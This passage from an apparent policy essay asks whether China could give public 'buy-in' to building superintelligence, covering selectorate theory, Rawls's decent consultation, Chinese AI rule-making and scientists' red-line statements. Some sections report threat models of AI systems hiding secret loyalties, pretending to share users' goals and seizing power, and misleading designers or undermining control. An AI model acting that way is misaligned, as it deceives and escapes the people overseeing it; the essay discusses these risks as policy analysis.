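All of them would also die if superintelligence killed everyone, but this will affect their decisions only if they think it could happen. Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie specialist on Chinese AI policy, told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Xi sees AI as improving a huge number of industries. He said people in the United States judge each new development by whether it means that artificial general intelligence is close, but China's leaders do not start from that question. If he is right, the Standing Committee is probably thinking much more about AI's uses in industry than about extinction.

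Chinese AI companies may be more ambitious than the country's politicians. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that DeepSeek and Moonshot name artificial general intelligence as their goal, and that Chinese firms take self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe. He also said these firms expect to build on American companies' work on security and alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend). So the people best placed to warn China's leaders may be assuming that American companies will solve these problems.

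The growth of these companies could also change whose support the leader needs. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire (2026), a political scientist at Arizona State University, points out that one of Xi's closest allies runs the new Central Science and Technology Commission. The state has also promoted AI firms that follow Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. Kaire suspects that people who owe their success to Xi could become an alternative base of support and give him more freedom in dealing with established elites, but admits that nobody knows yet how far this has gone.

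Kaire mainly studies what dictators do when economic reform threatens the insiders who keep them in power. A leader can ignore weak insiders, but he often appeases strong ones by repressing outsiders. Mexico's presidents, for example, compensated their party's elite for accepting market reforms by cracking down on an opposition they had long tolerated. If Chinese leaders did the same with AI, they might appease worried ministers and generals by cracking down on the new technology entrepreneurs, without halting the technology.

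### Machines in place of supporters

Rulers have always needed supporters because only people could do the work of governing and fighting. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this need. At present soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can obstruct orders and workers can strike. A ruler whose robots and AI systems obeyed only him would not need to win any of these people over. He could later replace even the allies who had helped him reach that position.

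In the worked example, a ruler with a very large selectorate spends about 10 to keep ten supporters. If machines do the work of eight of them, he needs to spend only 2. If machines do the work of all ten, he has no political reason to provide anything for anyone, and the size of the selectorate no longer matters.

Forethought describes AI far beyond today's, with robots good enough to replace human soldiers. It expects military competition to push governments into using such systems before the systems have adequate safeguards. It also expects pressure to make them follow the law, not only the leader's orders. That would protect people less in China, because the Party controls the courts.

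Members of the winning coalition could foresee this. A general who expects robots to replace his soldiers has good reason to oppose the robots while he still commands soldiers. But he would have to find a rival leader to support, and that rival, once in power, would have the same reason to replace the general. The change would probably also be gradual, and a minister is unlikely to risk prison over any one system that replaces a few hundred clerks. Coalition members who would all be safer if they acted together may each wait for someone else to start.

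AI could also make an authoritarian ruler less secure. Forethought warns that the head of an AI company, in an autocracy or a democracy, could build systems with secret loyalties that pass every security test and later help him seize power. Replacing 100,000 soldiers with robots might also leave a ruler with a small coalition that was much harder to control, because he would depend on whoever trained, updated and inspected the robots' software. If he needed ten engineers for this work and only twenty people in the country were qualified, he would move from the bottom row of the earlier table to the top one, and the cost of keeping his ten supporters would rise from 10 to 50.

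The machines might also be loyal to no one. Forethought considers a coup in which AI pretends to share its user's goals, then takes power for itself. Veitch (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, thinks authoritarian states are "just as vulnerable" to autonomous AI as democracies. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, he argues that law controls people and companies by threatening them with sanctions, which do not motivate an AI agent. One of his examples is AI agents that run on blockchains (shared digital ledgers) and can manage money and computing power on their own. He compares the problem to pollution, which even the most autocratic government cannot stop from blowing across its borders.

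The comparison is not entirely convincing for China, where officials can cut power to a data centre without asking a judge. Veitch argues more convincingly that a state that used AI to run its surveillance, tax collection and army could not switch the AI off without also disabling much of its own government.

Whether AI would strengthen or weaken a ruler depends largely on whether he can check what it will do. No laboratory has solved that problem yet, as OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted. A cautious dictator may therefore have more to fear from an early superintelligence than from his generals, because he knows how to watch them. But a ruler who expected his generals to overthrow him next year might risk building one anyway.

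### Doubts about the theory

Critics have challenged both the evidence for selectorate theory and its usefulness for countries like China. In their 2003 book, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reported that countries with larger winning coalitions had better health, less illiteracy and faster economic growth. But they estimated coalition size partly from data that scholars also use to measure democracy, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.8. The apparent benefits of larger coalitions might therefore come from other features of democracy.

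The book tried to rule this out by controlling for democracy. But *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) showed that the book controlled only for the part of each country's democracy score that the sizes of the coalition and selectorate did not predict. Everything that coalition size and democracy had in common therefore counted as an effect of coalition size, just as it would have if the book had left democracy out.

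When Clarke and Stone used the actual scores, 33 of the 70 results they checked lost statistical significance or reversed. The original method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70. The book's estimate of nearly 13.5 extra years of life expectancy under the largest coalitions was more than four times the corrected figure. The effect on government spending reversed, with larger coalitions associated with lower spending, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

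The theory's creators accepted the criticism of their method but not the conclusion drawn from it (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), *Retesting Selectorate Theory*). They ran new tests without that method and found that coalition size had a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of the 31, coalition size explained more than the other aspects of democracy. Two of them have since built a new measure of W from V-Dem's data and compared it with eight common indicators of regime type (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), *A new indicator of coalition size*).

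Even if the theory holds on average, it may be wrong about China. Gallagher and Hanson (2013) argue in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory* that it predicts every Communist state should resemble North Korea, where a narrow elite represses the population and does little for its welfare. China's winning coalition is also tiny, but its government has built roads and schools and overseen rapid growth while continuing to repress its opponents. The theory does not easily explain this combination because it counts freedom of speech and assembly as public goods and assumes that rulers provide them together with other public goods.

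Chinese officials have often combined rewards with repression. When workers went on strike during the state-sector layoffs of the late 1990s, officials in many cases paid their back wages and arrested their leaders. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith revised selectorate theory in 2009 to allow for revolts by people outside the selectorate, but they still treated political freedoms and economic benefits together. In a 2005 article, Bueno de Mesquita and George Downs argued that autocrats can provide the public goods that help the economy while withholding those that help opponents organise. This fits China better, but Hanson and Gallagher point out that the article doesn't use the concepts of the selectorate or the winning coalition.

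Another of their objections matters more for superintelligence. The theory treats supporters as interchangeable, each wanting the same things from the ruler, but Gallagher and Hanson argue that who is in the coalition matters at least as much as its size. After 1978, Deng Xiaoping and his allies turned China towards markets without noticeably enlarging the ruling group. They gave more power to provincial officials who benefited from the reforms, and those officials then supported further reform. A V-Dem policy brief also reports research suggesting that the diversity of a regime's supporters, as well as their number, affects how long it lasts.

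A leader who wanted superintelligence could copy Deng by promoting people who expected to gain from AI until hardly anyone in the winning coalition had a reason to object. The coalition's size (W) would not change, so an outsider who only counted supporters would not notice. The coalition's approval would be poor evidence that the project was safe, because the leader would have chosen its members partly for their enthusiasm.

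In a 2015 article, *Power Tool or Dull Blade*, Gallagher and Hanson called the theory "a blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule, partly because its main concepts are hard to apply where no effective formal rules govern how one leader replaces another. This criticism seems fair for China, where specialists disagree about who belongs to the selectorate. The theory is still a useful reminder that even Xi needs somebody's support. But finding out whose support he needs, and what those people want from AI, takes detailed knowledge of Chinese politics.

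### Whose assent ought to matter

Selectorate theory concerns whose support keeps a ruler in power, which is a separate question from who has a right to be consulted. The barons and the pope could make John king of England in 1199 without the agreement of the peasants who then had to obey him. If the Standing Committee and the leading generals all backed superintelligence, an analyst could reasonably predict that China would try to build it. Their backing would not be public buy-in, because more than a billion other people in China would face the danger without having had a say.

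In the theory's terms, the buy-in condition requires a ruler to accept a winning coalition of hundreds of millions of people for this one decision. He has no obvious reason to agree, since rulers do best with a small coalition and a large selectorate. His supporters have somewhat different interests. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that coalition members want to be harder to replace, which they can achieve by making the coalition much larger or by keeping both the coalition and the selectorate small. Generals who feared that machines would replace them might therefore favour giving more people a say over AI, even if they cared nothing for democracy. But they would more likely prefer a small, closed group, which would protect their privileges without consulting the public.

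Persuading the people whose support the leader needs would still be a sensible first step toward stopping a Chinese superintelligence project. If scientists convinced the Standing Committee that superintelligence would kill its members, the committee might stop the project, which would make everyone in China safer. But the leaders could change their minds a year later, and the public would have no more say over superintelligence than before.

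## Rawls's decent consultation hierarchy and Chinese public consultation

A ruler who can stay in power without the public's support might still consult the public. The American philosopher John Rawls thought a government could do this well enough to deserve the respect of democracies. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he described a "decent consultation hierarchy", a non-democratic system in which every group has representatives whom the rulers must hear and answer before they decide. If such consultation counted as public support, a state could meet the condition without free elections.

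### What makes a people decent

Rawls calls a society that deserves this respect a "decent people", and sets two criteria for it. It must have no aggressive aims, which means that it pursues its interests through trade and diplomacy and respects other societies' independence. It must also have a legal system that does three things:

- it secures human rights for everyone, including subsistence, personal property, freedom from slavery and some freedom of conscience;
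- it imposes duties that people recognise as moral, not merely as orders backed by force;
- it serves an idea of the common good that judges and officials sincerely and reasonably believe in, and are willing to defend in public.

This list of human rights is short. It leaves out the equal right to vote, and it allows one religion to have privileges as long as nobody persecutes the others.

People in a decent society take part in politics as members of groups, such as a trade or a religious community, not as individual voters. Rawls borrowed a justification for this from Hegel, who thought that citizens voting individually would mostly consider their own economic interests, while a group's representatives would think more broadly. Rawls himself considered liberal democracy superior. He wanted to know what democracies should tolerate in other societies, so a decent people only has to be good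 enough to be tolerated.

His example is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country. Only Muslims can hold its highest political offices, but people of other faiths worship without fear and can command troops. Its consultation hierarchy follows six guidelines:

1. The rulers consult all groups.
2. Every person belongs to a group.
3. The body that represents a group includes some of the group's own members.
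4. The rulers weigh what each body says, and officials justify the decision if anyone asks them to.
5. The decision follows the country's special priorities.
6. Those priorities fit into a fair scheme of cooperation with explicit terms.

Officials in this system must answer dissent. Suppose the rulers plan a dam and the fishermen's council objects. The minister can't reply that fishermen don't understand engineering, because Rawls says officials who dismiss objectors as incompetent are running a paternalistic regime. He has to answer the objection itself, perhaps by explaining how the state will compensate for the lost fish. If the fishermen still disagree and explain why, they can protest again, and he owes them a fuller reply. The rulers can still build the dam after answering everyone conscientiously, though Rawls imagines that dissent of this kind has already led Kazanistan to reform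 women's rights.

Rawls has a separate category, benevolent absolutism, for a state that respects most human rights but gives its people no meaningful role in political decisions. He allows such a state to defend itself against attack but does not count it as well-ordered. He notes in passing that caliphs often consulted their subjects to secure their loyalty or to find out how strong the opposition was. In Lorentzen's model of protest in China, the government gathers information for much the same purpose. A ruler could therefore consult people often without running a decent consultation hierarchy.

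### Whether decent consultation could count as buy-in

Rawls did not write about superintelligence, but his account suggests an argument:

1. The buy-in condition exists so that no government exposes its people to a grave danger without giving them a real say.
2. A real say does not require a vote. It requires that someone speaks for each person's group, that people can object safely, and that the rulers answer objections and sometimes change their minds.
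3. A decent consultation hierarchy provides all of this.
4. So a decent people that consulted properly and then decided to build superintelligence would have met the condition.

The second step is the most doubtful. On the strict reading of buy-in, people must be able to change the decision by refusing, and in Kazanistan their refusal might not change it. Every group could object to superintelligence and receive a thoughtful reply, and the rulers could still go ahead. Rulers who sincerely served the common good probably wouldn't override everybody, but the public's protection would then depend on the rulers' character.

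Another objection is that focusing on groups can overlook the individuals within them. Pogge, in *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, criticised Rawls for changing his method when he moved from one society to the world. For one society, Rawls had derived principles of justice by imagining negotiators who represent individuals without knowing which ones. For international principles, his negotiators represent whole peoples. Charles Beitz also argued for starting from individuals. Kok-Chor Tan and Allen Buchanan objected that Rawls's version of toleration neglects dissenters within a tolerated society.

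Their objection is serious when the decision is whether to build superintelligence. A woman in Kazanistan might fear that superintelligence will kill her children, while the council representing her religious community supports building it. Rawls says that a member's chance to dissent often comes when the group chooses its representatives. If she loses the argument at that stage, the rulers may never hear her objection, and will record her community as in favour.

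Rawls's defenders have several replies. David Reidy argued in *Rawls on International Justice* (2004) that Rawls's position, once fully set out, is less vulnerable to the common criticisms than it appears. *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* answers the charge that Rawls approves of oppression. It argues that a state can use its power to limit differences among its people, for example by favouring one religion, without oppressing anyone. *Beyond Democracy Promotion* argues on practical grounds that Western governments would do better to recognise non-democratic decency than to promote democracy, and that this might even produce more democracies in the long run.

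These are good reasons for a democracy not to impose sanctions on Kazanistan, but weaker reasons for thinking that the woman has agreed to anything. Rawls says that decent societies do not treat their members as free and equal citizens, so foreigners can respect Kazanistan's institutions without treating its government's decision as her permission.

### When one people's decision endangers everyone

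Rawls's example also differs from superintelligence in whom it affects. He asked whether outsiders should tolerate Kazanistan's rule that only Muslims may hold high office, which affects the people of Kazanistan. A superintelligence built in one country could also kill people in others if it escaped human control.

Rawls did not design his theory for this case. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he worked out principles for a single society as if it were closed off from all others, and he added relations between peoples in a later step. Samuel Freeman, in the chapter on *The Law of Peoples* in his book *Rawls* (2007), defends this as the kind of simplification scientists often make when they set outside influences aside to study one thing at a time. The simplification is reasonable for questions about taxes or schools, but with superintelligence the effects on outsiders are a large part of the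 problem.

Suppose Kazanistan has 20 million people and wants to build a superintelligence that has a 5% chance of killing everyone on Earth. It consults every group for two years and answers every objection until they all agree, but the about 8 billion people in other countries have no say. Rawls's reasoning counts against Kazanistan, because he says that no people would accept losses to itself on the grounds that other peoples gain more. Taking a 5% chance of ending other societies would hardly respect their independence, even if Kazanistan wishes nobody harm and so is not aggressive in the ordinary sense.

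The same is true of a democracy that held a referendum, so the defect is not specific to consultation. The argument still holds in a much weaker form. If many peoples had to decide together whether to lift the prohibition, a decent consultation could perhaps count as Kazanistan's answer, and the others would not have to insist on elections there before accepting it. This would not let Kazanistan go ahead alone, and the woman's objection would still be unheard.

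### What changed in China's AI rules

China regularly asks the public to comment on draft rules for AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on generative AI, which produces text and images, on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. Its draft on human-like AI, which covers chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, was open for comment from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China and four co-issuing authorities adopted Interim Measures*. Both comment periods lasted thirty days, and both final texts differed noticeably from the drafts.

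Sun and Zeng compared the two versions of the 2023 measures in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. Cooley noted a further change, on users' identity, in *China Issues Measures on Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Singer and Sheehan described the draft rules for human-like AI in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (2026), and Latham & Watkins described the final rules in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

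| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI: training data | Companies must ensure it is accurate and objective | Companies must take effective measures to improve it |
| Generative AI: profiling users from what they type | Banned | Ban dropped |
| Generative AI: users' real identity | Companies must check it | Requirement dropped |
| Generative AI: fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations | Removed |
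| Human-like AI: training on users' conversations | Needs each user's separate consent | Needs separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Human-like AI: companionship for minors | Allowed with a guardian's permission | Virtual partners and family members banned for all minors |
| Human-like AI: services covered | Possibly almost all chatbots | Only those offering continuing emotional interaction |

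Most of these changes helped companies. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, wrote that the regulator had substantially revised the generative AI measures in response to public feedback. Sun and Zeng thought that several changes "appear attributable" to feedback from technology companies, including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from legal experts and research institutes linked to the industry ministry. Users lost the protection against profiling, and the final text gave them a new duty to uphold "core socialist values" when they use the technology.

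The influence of companies on the human-like AI rules is harder to establish. Singer and Sheehan predicted in February 2026 that the regulator would soften or remove the consent requirement because it would badly hurt companies, almost all of which train their models on users' conversations. The regulator did soften it, but officials may have recognized the problem on their own. The regulator evidently had other concerns too, since the stricter rule for minors was probably not a concession to companies.

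Chinese AI rules do change after people comment on them, though the comments may not be the cause. In the United States, too, companies have more influence over regulations than ordinary people do. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) found that federal agencies tended to revise draft rules in the direction that business commenters wanted. But an American agency must respond to significant comments, and a court can strike down its rule if it doesn't. Rawls likewise requires officials in Kazanistan, his imagined decent society, to reply to dissent.

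### China against Rawls's guidelines

China does not qualify as a decent people on Rawls's terms. In August 2022 the United Nations human rights office reported that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. The Chinese government rejected the report, but if the office was even partly right, China fails the requirement to secure everyone's human rights. A state can still consult well on one subject while behaving badly on others, so China's consultation can still usefully be compared with Kazanistan's.

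Rawls's rulers must consult all groups, which requires more than letting anyone comment, as China did with the two AI drafts. Baidu has lawyers who read draft regulations, but a delivery rider might not hear of one before the thirty-day comment period ends. The draft on human-like AI reached a wider audience, and Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports heated discussion among people working in AI and commentary from independent media. Many more people have a direct interest in chatbot companions than in training data.

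China also has something like Kazanistan's representative bodies. The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body, has seats for religious communities, ethnic minorities, trade unions, scientists and eight small parties that accept the Communist Party's leadership. Most people could find a group there that nominally represents them. However, the Party controls who gets a seat, and people cannot form their own group and ask to join. Opponents of superintelligence would need existing members to take up their cause, as Zhao Yufen and others did for the residents of Xiamen.

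China's record on the duty to justify decisions is mixed. Officials published a question-and-answer text saying that the generative AI measures carried out Xi Jinping's instructions, promoted the technology's healthy development and put existing laws into effect. This is a partial justification, but Rawls requires officials to reply to the objections people made. The regulator published no such reply, so Sun and Zeng had to infer whose comments had mattered.

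Experts can at least renew their objections after the government has decided. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* ("Precise regulation of human-like AI interaction services"), a 2026 article by Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin in a Sun Yat-sen University journal, criticised the final rules on human-like AI for unclear definitions and for using too simple a standard to decide which users are vulnerable. Some experts also help to write the technical standards that settle what a rule means in practice. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on the main standards committee, proposed three tests for an "emotional interaction", and a conversation that met any two would fall under the rules. The state already takes these experts seriously, and their arguments are about how to regulate well.

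China comes closest to Kazanistan in stating its priorities openly. The 2023 measures give equal emphasis to development and security, and Kawashima Fujio (2025) describes the final text as a sharp turn towards innovation after a draft that stressed control. But Rawls also wants those priorities to fit fair terms of cooperation that the rulers themselves honour. China has no independent court to hold the Party to such terms, so people have to trust the Party to keep them.

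### Deliberation without democracy

Baogang He and Mark Warren (2011), in *Authoritarian Deliberation*, describe this mixture by distinguishing deliberation from democracy. Deliberation means influencing people by persuasion, while democracy means giving people some power, such as a vote, over decisions that affect them. A government can have one without the other. They thought that China's experiments might strengthen authoritarian rule or eventually lead towards democracy. Since 2011, the first has looked much more likely.

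The township of Zeguo, in Zhejiang province, held one of the best-known experiments in 2005. Officials had a list of thirty possible building projects but could afford only about a dozen. Some 235 residents, most of them chosen by lot, studied the list, discussed it in small groups, questioned experts and then ranked the projects. The local people's congress adopted the ones they ranked highest. The residents had real influence, and in some ways the process went further than Kazanistan's, because ordinary people took part and officials followed their ranking. But the officials had drawn up the list. Beijing could hold similar meetings about superintelligence in every province and ask people which safety rules they preferred, without asking whether anyone should build it.

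Consultation can also produce the approval that a government then cites. In a survey experiment reported in *Consultative Authoritarianism and Its Limits* (2017), Rory Truex showed a random group of Chinese internet users the websites where people can comment on draft national laws. These users became more satisfied with the regime and thought it more responsive, but the effect was limited to less educated people with little political access. If a consultation on superintelligence raised support mainly among the people least likely to affect the result, the increase would still count as buy-in in a later poll.

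The Party describes this system as "whole-process people's democracy", a phrase that developed from a remark Xi made in Shanghai in 2019. *China: Democracy That Works*, a government white paper published in 2021, argues that people in a real democracy take part at every stage, through elections, consultation, decision-making, management and oversight, while voters in other countries take part only at elections. Officials cite the civil code that China adopted in 2020, which drew about a million comments from more than 400,000 people.

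The criticism of elections has some force, since a public that could comment on every step of a project would have opportunities that most voters lack. A Chinese official could also point out that Rawls limits dissent to the basic framework of a society's idea of the common good. The official might argue that if Kazanistan can rule out some objections, China can rule out challenges to the Party.

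Rawls would have to answer that the framework protects the people as well as the rulers. It guarantees everyone's human rights and obliges officials to assume that a critic may have a point. When China's minister of state security begins his account of AI's dangers with "hostile forces" spreading rumours, he gives officials a reason not to listen to critics. Under whole-process democracy, the Party also leads every stage, so people can comment on what it proposes but can't overrule it.

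The process does not cover every stage of AI development either. The 2023 measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, and the 2026 rules apply only to services for the public. Latham & Watkins mentions separate March 2026 rules that require ethics committees for AI work that may pose ethical risks, and expert review for some of that work, but these involve experts, not the public. A laboratory could therefore build a superintelligence for the state's own use without being subject to either set of rules the public commented on.

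## Chinese scientists' support for red lines as a partial substitute

Chinese officials listen to experts more readily than to the public, and some of the country's most eminent computer scientists want strict limits on advanced AI. They have signed several international calls for red lines, meaning AI capabilities or behaviours that developers or states agree never to allow. At least three of them also signed the Statement. If nobody can freely ask the Chinese public about superintelligence, perhaps these scientists' views could partly substitute for public opinion.

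### Who signed what

Four people appear repeatedly on these lists, and all of them hold senior posts in institutions close to the state. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, is dean of Tsinghua University's College of AI and has received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping. Xue Lan directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng Yi is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. The *People's Daily* interviewed him about superintelligence. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

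In October 2023 Yao and Zhang founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with two Western scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It proposes five red lines:

- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create new systems at least as capable, without explicit human approval and assistance.
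- No AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

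The red line on deception is needed to enforce the others, because a test for dangerous abilities is useless if the system can hide them. IDAIS wants governments to register the largest models and training runs, and developers to show that their systems will not cross any of the red lines. Countries whose rules fall short would lose access to global markets.

These red lines would not prohibit superintelligence. A system could outperform everyone at everything without crossing any of the five. A laboratory could use AI to build a more capable successor if a person approved and helped. The text does not specify who that person should be, so one engineer might be enough, and it does not require the public's approval.

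In July 2025 the group met in Shanghai and focused on AI deception. According to IDAIS, the signatories warned that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. They called for mandatory safety evaluations, research into systems that are safe by design, and "global verifiable red lines" with an international body to coordinate standards and checks.

That September, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the United Nations General Assembly. It urges governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. The organisers endorse no particular red lines, so signing the call shows support for having limits but not for any specific limit.

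The signatures for the dialogues below come from IDAIS's own lists. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Yao and Zhang as signatories of the Statement.

| Text | Yao | Xue | Zeng | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Oxford, 2023 | Signed | Not listed | Signed | Signed |
| IDAIS, Beijing, 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| IDAIS, Venice, 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not listed |
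| IDAIS, Shanghai, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Not listed | Signed |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| The Statement, 2025 | Signed | Not confirmed | Signed | Signed |

The head of the AI developer Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research also signed the Beijing text, and Zhipu joined the Global Call as a company under its newer name, Z.ai. But only the Statement makes public approval a condition for building superintelligence.

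### A safety institute without a staff

Yao, Xue and Zeng also helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China presents as its counterpart to the government safety institutes in Britain and the United States. It debuted in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry.

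In June 2025 the association had no apparent staff or budget of its own, while its British counterpart had more than 100 employees and £50 million a year. It did not test AI models itself, though some of its members did. Its main job was to represent China abroad, and its website was only in English. Its name lists safety before development in English but after it in Chinese.

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who has signed several of the IDAIS statements, said the association was set up with government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish its exact relationship to the government. A document presented at its launch, eleven months after the Beijing meeting, promoted much the same idea as that meeting, calling for scientific consensus on red lines and for early-warning thresholds for AI that might threaten human existence.

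### Knowledge, permission to speak and representation

A Chinese scientist's endorsement of a red line could provide expert knowledge, show what the leadership tolerates, or represent the public. The evidence is strongest for expert knowledge. Yao and Zeng understand the technology, and they reached the same conclusions as Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton despite their countries' rivalry. Zeng appeared alongside Xue and the Future of Life Institute's Max Tegmark at a panel on Capitol Hill in April 2026 (Tsinghua I-AIIG, 2026). Zeng said that nobody had scientific evidence of a way to keep superintelligence safe enough, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of quotations compiled by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence.

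That kind of knowledge is relevant to the scientific consensus that the Statement's safety condition requires. About two dozen people signed the Beijing text, and several of them were executives or diplomats, so it can't establish a consensus. But it takes fewer people to show that a consensus is missing. If Yao, Hinton and Bengio all think the danger is unsolved, no government can honestly claim that scientists broadly agree it has been solved.

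The signatures are also fairly good evidence of what the leadership tolerates. Singer and colleagues note that Chinese academics often carry policy ideas to leaders, and that university presidents are generally Party officials. After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by one of the organisers. Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify ‘red lines’ to prevent AI existential risks* took the officials' attendance as a hint of tacit support. The officials may simply have been polite to their guests, but Wei Kai's signature on the Shanghai text is stronger evidence, because he runs the AI institute at a research academy under the industry ministry.

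Xi seemed to share the scientists' concern when he warned about loss of control in July 2026, but scholars in DigiChina's *Forum* doubted that China's leaders share the safety community's worry about AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend. They pointed to an essay in *Qiushi*, published the day before his speech, that seemed to use "human control" more broadly, to mean preserving people's judgment and power. The leadership evidently allows the scientists' warnings and uses some of the same words, but this does not commit it to any of the five red lines.

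The evidence that these scientists represent the public is weak. Nobody chose them to speak for the public, and the public cannot replace them. They may not even speak for their own students. Most of the Peking and Tsinghua students polled in April 2024 did not believe that AI could threaten the human race, but that July Yao told a conference in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

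One could reply that a representative does not have to agree with the people she represents. A trustee who manages a child's savings protects the child's interests without following the child's instructions, and a scientist who tries to prevent extinction protects everyone's interests. This is a good defence of the scientists' warnings. But a trustee normally answers to a court, and she can't put the child's savings into a dangerous venture and claim that the child agreed. Expert opposition can therefore partly substitute for a public refusal, but expert approval would not help to meet the buy-in condition.

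### Soviet missile defence

Scientists have influenced authoritarian governments before. In the 1960s American scientists argued that defences against nuclear missiles were dangerous, because the other side would build more missiles to get through them. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this argument when the American defence secretary put it to him in June 1967. Yet in May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited such defences.

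In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista (1999) gives part of the credit to Soviet scientists. They heard the argument from American colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, a series of private meetings on nuclear weapons, and in a smaller study group, then took it to their leaders. Evangelista argues that outsiders struggle to reach the leaders of a centralised state, but that those leaders, once persuaded, can change policy quickly because few people can block them. IDAIS has much the same design, with private meetings followed by a session with officials.

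The Soviet leaders also signed because their own defences worked poorly and they feared that American ones would be better. The Soviet public took no part in the decision. Scientists could make arguments in closed meetings that could end their careers if made publicly. In 1967 Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, asked for permission to publish an article in favour of limiting missile defences, and the leadership refused. He lost his access to secret work after an essay of his appeared abroad the following year.

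### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. More than a hundred Chinese scientists quickly published a joint statement calling the experiment crazy. A court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019, and implanting a gene-edited embryo became a crime in China in 2021.

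Scientists' demands may not be the main reason the state enforced this red line. Chinese guidelines already forbade what He had done, the affair had embarrassed the government around the world, and no strategic programme depended on editing babies. The state also acted only after the twins were born, and with superintelligence, punishment after the event might come too late.

The affair also shows that scientists and the public can differ. A survey of about 4,700 Chinese people, which MIT Technology Review cited when it broke the story, found that more than 60% favoured legalising the editing of children's genes to treat or prevent disease. The scientists' letter did not necessarily contradict them, because someone could want the technique legalised once it was safe and still be appalled that He had used it so early. But a foreigner who read only the letter would not have known that most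 of those surveyed favoured legalisation.

### The 2006 climate assessment

Climate policy is the most encouraging precedent. For years China resisted binding emissions cuts, and some commentators called the issue a "low-carbon conspiracy" meant to hold the country back. Twelve government agencies then spent four years studying what climate change would do to China. Their national assessment, published in 2006, found that worsening droughts and other effects already threatened the country's ecosystems and food supply. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, regards this as a major turning point, because leaders began to see climate change as a danger to China and not just a foreign demand.

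The case closely resembles AI, where Chinese officials and state media have also treated Western calls to slow down as attempts at containment. But policy changed slowly after the assessment. In 2007 President Hu Jintao still insisted that rich countries should cut emissions first, and clean technology became a core part of China's five-year plan only in 2011. Chan also attributes China's investment in clean energy partly to its dependence on imported oil and gas. Strategic interests might instead favor building superintelligence.

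Scientists wrote the climate assessment for the government, at its request. A similar Chinese study of superintelligence, ordered by the State Council and covering the danger to China, would probably influence Beijing more than another international statement. It still wouldn't show what the public wanted. Chan notes that open climate denial stopped after 2011, and that the authorities may have censored it. If so, the government silenced dissenters after experts had persuaded it.

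### Scientists who depend on the state

The most obvious objection to relying on these scientists is that the state pays for most of their work. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money". A 2016 law puts charities under the Party's leadership, and another requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and has the security authorities oversee them. Before that law, many Chinese non-profits got 80–90% of their funding from abroad, but within a few years they were getting the same share from Chinese sources.

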